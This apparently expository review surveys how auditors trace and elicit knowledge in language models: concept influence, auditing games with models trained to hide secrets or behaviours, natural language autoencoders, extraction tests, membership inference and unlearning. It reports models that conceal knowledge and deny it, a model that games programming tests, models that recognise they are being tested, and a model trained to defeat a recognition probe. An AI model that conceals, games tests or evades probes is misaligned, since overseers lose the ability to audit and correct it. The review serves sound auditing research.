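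Here $f_v(x)$ is the strength of the direction on a test prompt $x$. Ordinary influence functions tend to favour documents that share words with the query. Kowal and colleagues expected to find documents related in meaning by targeting a concept instead.

Researchers tested Concept Influence on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. They then used Concept Influence to rank the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil" or sycophantic behaviour, removed the most influential ones and trained again. In all four datasets, this reduced the bad behaviour more than removing the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. In the dataset of insecure code, training on all the examples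 gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the most influential ones gave a score roughly ten times as high.

Concept Influence takes about as long as ordinary influence functions. A simpler method, which measures how strongly each example activates the direction, was 20 times faster. It worked well when the training data resembled the test prompts, but sometimes failed completely on less similar data, such as maths problems containing mistakes. On a real dataset of conversations, it did best. A model trained on the 5% of examples it rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and had an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

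These tests cover broad character traits, and success on them may not carry over to facts. If an auditor aimed Concept Influence at a "Sidney Lumet" feature, it would presumably favour documents that activate that feature. An obituary that never mentions 12 Angry Men might rank above a short listing that links him to the film. With a feature for the film, a document that never mentions Lumet might rank above the listing, and neither feature represents the link between the two. Concept Influence also changes only the target of the earlier formula, so it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy.

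In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a linear formula that combines 75 features chosen from Llama 3.2 3B to predict how likely the model is to refuse a request. For each of 200 training examples, they then took a single training step and measured how the features and refusals changed. This shows how each example would alter the features' weights in the formula. They could identify examples that mainly affected an unintended feature, and leaving such examples out of training improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

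The formula predicts the model's refusals only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was 69.6% accurate, while always guessing the more common outcome would give 68.0%. The gain over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful requests, with 63.9% against 50%. Like Concept Influence, the method deals with a general behaviour. It also measures what an example would do to the model now, so an auditor could not use it to find which text taught the model a fact during its original training.

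### Searching a dataset by feature

Features can also help people search the training data directly. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Nick and Lily describe running a collection of texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recording each feature's highest strength in each text. This let them compare datasets, group texts by style of reasoning, or look for features that occur together unusually often. In a test with planted patterns, the method worked even when only 10 of 10,000 texts contained the pattern, while a language model that read the texts found the patterns unreliably.

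This is useful for discovering what a dataset contains, especially properties such as tone that a word search would miss. But the model that processes the texts doesn't have to be the one being audited, so the results describe the data and aren't evidence of what another model learned from it. For a named film and director, an ordinary word search would probably work just as well.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) comes closer to investigating where a model's behaviour came from. It searches for documents that strongly activate features that induce misaligned behaviour. The paper states that this is a correlation and doesn't establish that the documents helped to create the features. The models' training data was not public, so the search covered an open corpus that is probably similar. The method can suggest what kind of text might have shaped a feature,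 but the documents it finds may never have been in the training data.

### STRIDE and single training items

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, also work with activations, but without a feature dictionary. They divide the training data into overlapping random groups. For each group, they learn a small correction, computed from the model's activations, that shifts the output as extra training on that group might. Applying every correction to a query gives one measured effect per group. STRIDE then looks for a set of individual influences that would explain all the measurements:

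$$y \approx M w$$

The vector $y$ holds the measured effects of the groups, $M$ records which documents are in which groups, and $w$ holds the unknown influence of each document. The largest case has 1,000 measurements for about 11.4 million documents, so infinitely many solutions would fit. STRIDE picks one in which most documents have no influence.

To check such estimates, researchers train models on different subsets of the data and measure how well the predicted effects correlate with the real ones, with 1 being a perfect score. STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.18 on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. It beat every other method in the comparison and was more than ten times as fast as its closest competitor, but a correlation this low leaves most of the variation unexplained.

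STRIDE's two main assumptions also fit our film badly. The first is that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members, which is false for the 1,000 documents that name Lumet. If each group held a tenth of the corpus, removing one would leave about 900 of those documents, the model would still know the answer, and every measurement would be zero. The second is that few documents matter. Dagli and colleagues calculate that finding 50 influential documents among 11.4 million takes roughly 617 groups. By the same rule, finding 1,000 would take about 9,300 groups.

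A fact that appears in only a handful of documents is a more promising case, and one of their experiments resembles it. They mixed copies of problems from a maths test into the training data of a small Qwen model, then tested whether attribution could find the copy of each test problem. LoGRA, an established gradient method, found 62% of them, and LoGRA and STRIDE together found 74%; chance would find about 1%. This test comes closer to tracing a single item than any other test of these newer methods.

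Even here, AirRep, a method that measures how similar texts are, found more. It recovered about 90% of the copies of problems the model had memorised. But it also recovered 94% of the copies of problems the model had not memorised, so a match did not show whether the model had learned from the text.

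## Do features help an auditor find knowledge that a model does not reveal?

A model whose weights link 12 Angry Men to Sidney Lumet will usually name him when asked who directed the film. But training can teach a model to withhold information. Some developers, for example, train their models to avoid certain political subjects. Reading activations ought to be especially useful in these cases, because a model that acts on information must represent it somewhere, even if its answers never mention it.

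Researchers test this with *auditing games*. They train a model to hold something it won't state, then see whether an auditor can find it with a given set of tools. Since the researchers know the answer, they can compare tools by how often each leads to a correct guess. The auditor may be a team of people, but is now more often another language model, which can repeat the same audit many times. In the games so far, feature dictionaries have helped in some cases, but well-designed questioning has usually helped more.

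### Three models with secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they have it:

- The *Taboo* model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word. Its 300 training conversations don't contain the word either, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
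- The *User Gender* model gives advice that always suits a woman, or in another version always a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. It also had to infer this from examples.
- The *Side Constraint* model finds an extra instruction in its prompt, written in a code called Base64. It follows the instruction, for instance by replying in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction was.

The first two secrets are stored knowledge, since nothing in the prompt supplies them. The third comes from an encoded instruction in the prompt, and that model has stored the tendency to decode the instruction and not reveal it.

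Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked the Taboo model to pick any word and give hints about it. If it had learned its secret word, it should pick that one. On tests like this, all three kinds of model did much better than the original models, and about as well as an original model given the secret in its prompt.

The auditor was a small language model that was given one prompt, the reply and the output of one tool. It was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word, five at the instruction and one at the gender. A random guess at the gender would be right half the time.

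### Ranking features by strength and rarity

A public dictionary may have hundreds of active features for one short conversation, so Cywiński and colleagues needed a way to choose which ones to show the auditor. They gave each feature $f$ a score:

$$\text{score}_f = \bar{a}_f \times \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average strength over the examined tokens, and $d_f$ is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. The formula adapts a rule from search engines that gives more weight to a word if few documents use it.

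Suppose a feature for polite requests has an average strength of 2 and is active on a tenth of all tokens. Its score is 2 × log 10, or about 4.6. A feature for women's health has an average strength of 1 but is active on one token in 10,000, so it scores log 10,000, or about 9.2. The auditor would see the women's health feature first, although it is half as strong.

The auditor received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens whose vectors were most similar to the features' directions. Two other tools did not use a dictionary. The *logit lens* treats the residual stream in a middle layer as if it were the model's final vector and converts it into scores for the next token. The other tool lists the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the residual stream.

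When the questions were ordinary, such as a request for a hint, these tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original model, before it was trained on the secret. That information didn't help the auditor and was sometimes misleading. The Side Constraint model was a partial exception, because the original could already decode some Base64. The control is important because a feature for women's health might be active just because the user asked about pregnancy. It would then be active in the original model too, and would not be evidence about the secret.

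Feature descriptions were less useful than lists of tokens. Cywiński and colleagues explain that their secrets were specific, so a token could point directly to the answer, while descriptions were broader and varied in quality. The secrets probably made the dictionaries look more useful than they would in many real audits, because gold, the moon and gender are common concepts that dictionaries nearly always cover. A secret about an obscure film might have no feature.

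### Refusing without using the secret

Ordinary questions make the secret fairly easy to find because the replies contain clues. Cywiński and colleagues therefore also asked for the secret directly, and the models mostly responded with refusals, which contain no clues.

On these direct questions, the best methods used only text. They either made stating the secret the natural way to continue the conversation or stopped the model from writing as the assistant that had learned to keep it. They succeeded more than 90% of the time with the User Gender and Side Constraint models. With these two models, the tools that read activations did better than no tool but worse than the text-only methods. Hardly anything worked with the Taboo model, whose training had strongly suppressed the English word.

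Internal methods fell short mainly because a model can refuse without activating the secret. If someone asks the Taboo model for its word, the question alone is enough to trigger a refusal. The model doesn't need to retrieve "gold", so "gold" appears in the activations of only some replies. The weights still hold the secret, but on most of these prompts a dictionary can't detect it in the activations.

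An auditor should therefore read the activations while the model is using the secret. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to name the director of 12 Angry Men, Sidney Lumet. If the auditor asks who directed the film, the model might activate little more than features related to refusal, but it would be more likely to retrieve Lumet if asked how the film resembles its director's later work, even if it then avoided his name.

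### A correction to the training data

For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on material connected with the secrets. This biased the models' activation patterns towards their secrets and made internal methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. In the corrected version, the training data contained ten times as many unrelated conversations as examples that introduced the secret.

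Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the same problem more generally. Training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. This probably happens because nothing in such training discourages the bias. If every training conversation is about gold, a model can be biased towards gold all the time without making any of its answers worse. Including unrelated conversations in the training penalises that constant bias.

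In any auditing game with a recently implanted secret, a tool that finds the secret may be detecting the model's bias towards that subject on unrelated prompts. The tool could then fail on facts from a model's original training, because a model that learned about Lumet from a few hundred documents among billions should not lean towards Lumet when someone asks for a soup recipe.

### Facts that later training suppressed

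A better test would use facts that a model learned in the ordinary way and that its developer later taught it to conceal. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues found such facts in models from Chinese developers (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse, change the subject or make false claims. But they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have stored at least some of the facts.

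Casademunt and colleagues mainly studied two Qwen3 models. They had another model write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for testing. To decide what a good answer should contain, they asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times and split its answers into separate facts. They kept those that appeared at least three times and that a different model confirmed. This left more than 1,500 facts, such as that people use candles and the image of Tank Man to remember the Tiananmen protests.

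They then sampled ten answers per question from the Qwen models and recorded which facts each answer stated, omitted or contradicted. In one measure, they counted a fact as revealed if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

Three methods most reliably made the answers more truthful: having the model continue a text instead of using the chat format, putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt, and training the model on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. None of these needs a feature dictionary. The most effective methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method stopped the false answers completely.

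The honesty training is especially good evidence that the weights already held the facts, because its examples were unrelated to Tiananmen or Xinjiang. The same reasoning applies to Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments.

Activations were useful for a related task, detecting false answers. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did this about as accurately as asking the censored model to judge its own answers, which worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. But the probes don't supply the correct answer. If a model answered that Billy Wilder directed 12 Angry Men, a probe might show that the answer was false without identifying Lumet as the director.

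The study has two limits as a test of stored facts. The list of 1,500 facts comes from a different model, so a Qwen model that never states one of them may be concealing it or may never have learned it. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions they always refused, which favours facts that are relatively easy to bring out.

### Hidden behaviours are a different target

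In most of the larger auditing games, the model has a hidden behaviour, such as flattering every user or favouring one country's interests. Such a behaviour affects many answers, so an auditor can find it by watching what the model does, even if the model never describes it. A fact about one film affects almost no answers until someone asks about that film. Success at finding hidden behaviours is therefore only indirect evidence that a tool could find hidden facts.

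For Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objectives audit, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study of *reward models* (programs that score a chatbot's answers during training). According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The audit therefore involves both behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and something closer to a stored fact, which is what the model learned about the supposed study.

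Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. The teams had more than one kind of tool, so this result doesn't show how much the feature dictionary contributed.

Bricken and colleagues got a clearer result in a later experiment, which replaced the teams with a language model. This auditor could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the audited model, including the invented documents, but failed with a dictionary trained on text without them. An auditor who already had those documents could read them directly instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that dictionaries in such audits may mainly be a complicated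 way to search the training data. That would fit the earlier evidence that a dictionary's features depend on the text its makers choose.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained four models to show each one. They trained two of the four on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They also varied how they trained the models not to confess.

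The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and in most tests had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the investigation 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used only text and had a second language model write many different inputs for the model under audit. Simpler versions, in which the investigator wrote the inputs itself, gave no improvement. Feature dictionaries helped little with any of the four kinds of training.

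Features helped in one case. With a model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using chat with a dictionary. The dictionary showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But the investigator succeeded more often on the same model with other tools, in 15 runs with each of two of the text-only tools and in 14 with *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

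In other cases, the dictionary provided relevant information but the investigator didn't use it. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers without solving the problem. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and think it may narrow as investigators become more capable.

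The results also depended heavily on how the models had learned to conceal their behaviour. Some had learned from example conversations and were then penalised in training for confessing. With these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the investigator do worse. Text-only methods therefore led in this study mostly because of their results on models that were easier to audit.

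Text-only methods could also become less reliable as models improve, which Lindsey gives as a reason for Anthropic's growing interest in reading activations. More capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is already much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. This is a good argument for having internal tools, but it doesn't make feature dictionaries any better at finding knowledge that a model does not reveal.

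For stored facts, how Sheshadri and colleagues used the dictionary matters as much as the scores. They ran 50 general prompts through each model and collected the strongest features at each token. Such prompts can reveal a model that flatters everyone, but they would almost certainly not activate a link between one film and its director. An auditor looking for facts would therefore need prompts about the right subject.

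### Written descriptions in place of feature lists

The hidden-objectives model later became a test for a newer tool, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary sentences. An NLA has two parts, and both begin as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average error:

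$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. An NLA works on the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, but its intermediate form is text instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs that explained 60–80% of the variance in activations from several Claude models.

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the text is true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the passages the activations came from. In early runs without this step, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

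In the auditing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA, even without access to the model's training data. It succeeded in less than 3% of runs without one, even with other interpretability tools.

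The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned known biases of reward models, and a few named the Oxford study. Of all the tests on hidden behaviours, this one comes closest to finding a stored fact.

The verbalizer may have extracted the name from the activation, or it may have produced it from its own weights, which also contain what the audited model learned about the study because the verbalizer is a copy of that model. Either source would show that the audited model had stored the information, but only the first would show that the model was using it at that moment.

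The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and the result depended on choosing the right layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The NLA brought no benefit when the auditor could search the text from the first stage of training. In that case, the auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

NLA descriptions have also shown signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, which nobody had deliberately trained it to do. Anthropic found these signs on 26% of problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The measure also moved in the expected direction when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards or away from this recognition. But the model infers that it is being tested from its prompt, so detecting this recognition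 differs from revealing a stored fact about the world.

### False details

An NLA can invent things. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that the rate of false claims stayed much the same throughout training.

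They also found that true claims were more likely than false ones to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more. Both patterns hold only on average, and the second is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and try to confirm any important finding with another method.

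This is a serious problem for an audit of facts, because a fact usually consists of specific details. If an NLA described the activation at the end of "12 Angry Men" as about American courtroom dramas, an auditor could be fairly confident in that description. The words "directed by Sidney Lumet" would be more useful but also more likely to be wrong. An auditor can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but has no such text to check a claim about what the model has stored.

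A feature dictionary is less prone to fabrication than an NLA because it applies a simple formula to the activation. Its labels can still be misleading, but each feature has the same label wherever it is active, so an auditor can test the label on other text. NLAs also take far more computation. They generate up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

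### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When a developer has added a behaviour or a secret by fine-tuning, an auditor who also has the original model can look for what changed. Researchers at OpenAI did this by picking out the features whose activity changed most during a problematic fine-tuning, then steering each one to see whether it produced the unwanted behaviour. They point out that the features that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour. A feature could change a lot just because the fine-tuned model writes in a different style.

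Shone and Dunlap made the comparison with neurons in November 2026. Neurons are part of the model, so this doesn't require a dictionary or a choice of text to train one on. They studied models with hidden triggers, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from training data with no obvious connection to it. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. In a separate test, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

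A developer might train a model to stop naming Lumet. Comparing the model before and after that training would miss the link between him and the film if both versions still stored it. But the suppression would be new, and an auditor could use a change in neurons that promote "Lumet" to decide where to look. Shone and Dunlap also compared models before and after unlearning cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

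## Can an audit prove that a particular item is in the weights, or gone from them?

An audit can sometimes prove that an item is in a model's weights. If a model has no search tool, sees only a song's title, and writes out three verses word for word, the verses must have come from its weights. Nobody can prove in the same way that an item is gone. If the model fails to produce the verses, a test that the auditor hasn't tried might still bring them out.

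### Getting a model to reproduce a text

In an *extraction test*, the auditor gives the model the start of a text and checks whether it continues with the original words. If the model gives the correct token at position $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the probability that it reproduces a passage of $n$ tokens exactly is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

In fairly predictable prose, a model that has never seen the passage might give each correct token a probability of 0.3. For 50 tokens, $P$ is then about $7 \times 10^{-27}$, which is far too small for the model to match the passage by luck. A model that has memorised the passage might give each token 0.99, which makes $P$ about 0.61.

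Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) calculated such probabilities in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce 50-token passages from about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel at least half the time. The researchers could extract much less from most other books they tested. The models may still have learned something from those books, since a model can store a plot without the wording.

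Single facts are harder to prove because they are short, and a model that hasn't stored the answer might still guess Sidney Lumet one time in 20. An auditor can get stronger evidence by asking many questions whose answers nobody could work out. With four options each, the chance of getting 20 such questions right by luck is $0.25^{20}$, or about one in a trillion. But a score of 15 out of 20 would show only that the model has stored many of the facts, not which of the 15 correct answers were lucky guesses.

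Successful extraction doesn't identify the source either, since thousands of websites might quote the same chorus.

### Guessing what was in the training data

*Membership inference* means determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text, because models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it. But models also predict clichés and common phrases well. When Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several membership inference methods in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, most barely did better than guessing. Large models are usually trained on each text only once or a few times, which leaves little detectable difference between texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't.

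A high score can also mislead if the passages from the training data are older than the others, as they were in *The Attribution Blind Spot*.

Anyone who needs proof that a model trained on a text must know the method's false-positive rate, which is how often it flags texts the model never trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that nobody can measure this rate properly for an ordinary document. Measuring it would require comparable documents that could have been in the training data but happened not to be. Newer articles and articles by other people are not comparable enough.

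Some researchers recommend planting a random marker. A publisher could write 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and include it in its web pages. If a model later assigns that string a higher probability than any of the other 999, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that this would have happened without training on those pages. However, few publishers had planted such markers before today's models were trained, and a marker shows only that the model trained on the pages containing it.

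Deeb and Roger point out that membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, while an auditor worried about misuse needs to know whether the model holds a particular fact. Even perfect membership inference would not show this, because a model could train on a review that names Lumet and retain nothing from it, or learn his name from other pages.

### What courts and regulators have accepted

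In November 2025, a regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. GEMA, a German music rights society, had brought the case against OpenAI. The court's evidence was essentially an extraction test. It compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's responses to simple prompts, and considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The judgment was still open to appeal when the court announced it.

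The High Court in London reached a different result that month in Getty Images v Stability AI, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training during the trial, partly because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The judge held that the finished model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because it does not store or reproduce them. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. The two courts considered different laws, models and evidence, so the rulings don't show that language models store works and image models don't.

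The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 requires a developer who calls a model anonymous to show that the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must take into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Board lists resistance to extraction and membership inference among the relevant evidence. This standard limits risk without requiring proof that the data is absent, which seems sensible because nobody can supply that proof.

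Neither court relied on a feature dictionary or a model's activations to decide what the model contained, and the Board does not require developers to use either for that purpose.

### What it would mean for a fact to be gone

Developers who want to remove knowledge usually check their work by questioning the model. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that methods which change the weights treat answers to held-out questions as a sufficient sign of what knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger propose a stricter definition. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

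$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when the weights reveal nothing about the answer. In the paper's example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training text would have given that year, and the original weights would have differed slightly. Perfect unlearning would remove that difference, so even someone with unlimited time to study the weights could not tell which year was correct.

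Checking this directly would mean training many models on alternative histories, so auditors have to use indirect tests. Very small networks are an exception. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines three established unlearning techniques in a network whose concepts researchers can read from its weights. Nobody can yet read a large language model's weights this way.

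### A lie detector for multiple-choice questions

Police in some countries use the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner mentions the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. A suspect who recognises the true detail may respond to it more strongly, even while denying knowledge of it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this idea into a method called PIR (Probe of Internal Recognition).

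PIR gives the model a question with several answers and records the residual stream at the last token of each answer. It first needs some questions that the model is known to answer correctly. For each of these, PIR subtracts the average vector for the decoys from the vector for the correct answer, and then averages the results:

$$w = \text{average of } \left(x_{\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{\text{decoys}}\right)$$

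The direction $w$ represents what correct answers have in common within the model. On a new question, PIR scores each answer $j$ by $w \cdot x_j$ and picks the one with the highest score. Ten known questions were enough to find a good direction in Gemma 2 9B, and the method worked best in the middle layers.

Suppose the options for our film's director score 2.1 (Lumet), 0.6 (Elia Kazan), 0.4 (Billy Wilder) and 0.3 (Alfred Hitchcock). If the model answers "Wilder", the gap of 1.7 between the top score and the score of its answer suggests that it is withholding an answer it has stored. If the scores were instead 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, PIR would pick Kazan, but no option would stand out, and the model probably hasn't stored who directed the film.

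Dingeto trained Gemma 2 9B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger and wrongly when it didn't. On questions the model could answer but got wrong without the trigger, PIR picked the correct option 85% of the time. That rate fell to 30% on questions the model could not answer, close to the 25% expected from guessing. PIR also worked on two models that other researchers had modified to conceal abilities, with scores of 0.93 and 0.90.

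Unlearning gave a very different result. Dingeto treated Gemma with RMU, which disturbs the model's activations whenever it reads text on the unwanted subject. Recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39. It was 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer, and the 95% intervals for 0.39 and 0.35 overlap. Recognition dropped similarly in models that others had unlearned, though in one it fell only to 0.51. Dingeto concludes that PIR can distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't.

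These are averages over many questions, and PIR says much less about a single fact. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has hidden Lumet's name or never knew it, and PIR then picks Lumet. Using the two rates above, the probability that the model knows the answer rises to

$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.30} \approx 0.74$$

If PIR picks someone else, the probability falls to about 0.18. The size of the gap between scores adds some information, but as a detector for concealed answers it had an AUROC of 0.72 on Dingeto's own model and 0.85 to 0.89 on the two external ones. None of this would prove whether a particular item is in the weights.

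PIR also needs a list of candidate answers, and the concealment detector needs an earlier version of the model. PIR can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. A model can also learn to defeat PIR. When Dingeto trained one to suppress the recognition signal, its PIR score fell to the baseline while the model kept its abilities. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is absent if the developer had a reason to train against the test.

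### Unlearned models that still rank the right answer first

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap came to a less optimistic conclusion about unlearning. They examined public models that had been trained, by various methods, to forget cybersecurity knowledge. A Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives many of the figures. The usual test shows the model a question with four lettered options and records which letter it chooses. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, about what random guessing would produce.

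Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Some answers may have ranked first because their wording sounded plausible, but a majority is far more than the quarter expected by chance.

Examining the neurons helped show how the models hid the answers. Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the lettered test, had created something like a backdoor, in which text about the unwanted subject disrupts the model's computation. Other methods let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppressed it near the output. They did this largely by strengthening neurons that are active on all text, in most cases by a factor of 3 to 50.

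With two of the methods, the correct answer ranked first on only 32–47% of questions, so these models seemed to have forgotten more. But unlearning had shifted their activations in one common direction, and when the researchers removed this shift, the share rose to 72–84%. In several other models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour put some suppressed answers back in first place, and changes this small could hardly have supplied the answers.

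*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows the same effect in a toy network that compresses 16 inputs into 4 numbers and rebuilds them. The researchers trained the second half of the network to stop reproducing one input and left the first half unchanged. The AUROC for detecting that input from the output fell from 0.80 to 0.54. Restoring one parameter in the second half raised it to 0.66, and restoring the attached weights as well recovered the original function exactly. The 4 numbers had therefore carried the information throughout.

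Real deletion would probably be harder and less tidy. 新智元 reports that Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and that removing 15 of them took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. When they did this for the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. An auditor who saw only that answer could not tell whether the fact was gone from the weights or still there but suppressed.

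### Retraining on neighbouring facts

Deeb and Roger's retraining test looks for hidden facts without needing to know how the model hides them. They divided each set of removed facts into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the unlearned model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They also retrained the original model in the same way, to calculate

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

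The facts have to be independent, so that learning the year of one historical event, for example, doesn't help the model guess the year of another. For facts from the models' original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method tested. Much of the knowledge came back even after unlearning so aggressive that the model could only guess on unrelated questions.

Results differ for facts that a model has only just learned. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. After retraining, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so hardly anything was left to recover. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts like these, as did the tests of FeatureEdit, so they may make removal look easier than it is.

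A low recovery rate would not prove removal either, because retraining on some facts reveals others only if the model hides them all in a similar way. To make recovery harder, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birth years from 35% to 83%, but they accept that the test could fail if a model hid each fact in a separate part of its weights.

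Retraining can also exaggerate how much knowledge remains in a model. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, training on school mathematics raised the scores of five out of six unlearned models on the subject they were supposed to have forgotten. The mathematics contained none of the missing facts, so the models may have kept some of them. However, only 40–47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine when someone read them, and the rest had contradictory reasoning or garbled text. With four options, even a broken model picks many correct answers by luck, so an auditor should look at how far the overall score exceeds 25% and treat individual recoveries with caution.

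### Why recognition and retraining disagree

PIR suggests that RMU erases knowledge, while retraining suggests that RMU hides it. Both results can be right, because PIR tests whether a model's activations currently distinguish the correct answer from the decoys, and retraining tests whether the weights make the answer easy to recover.

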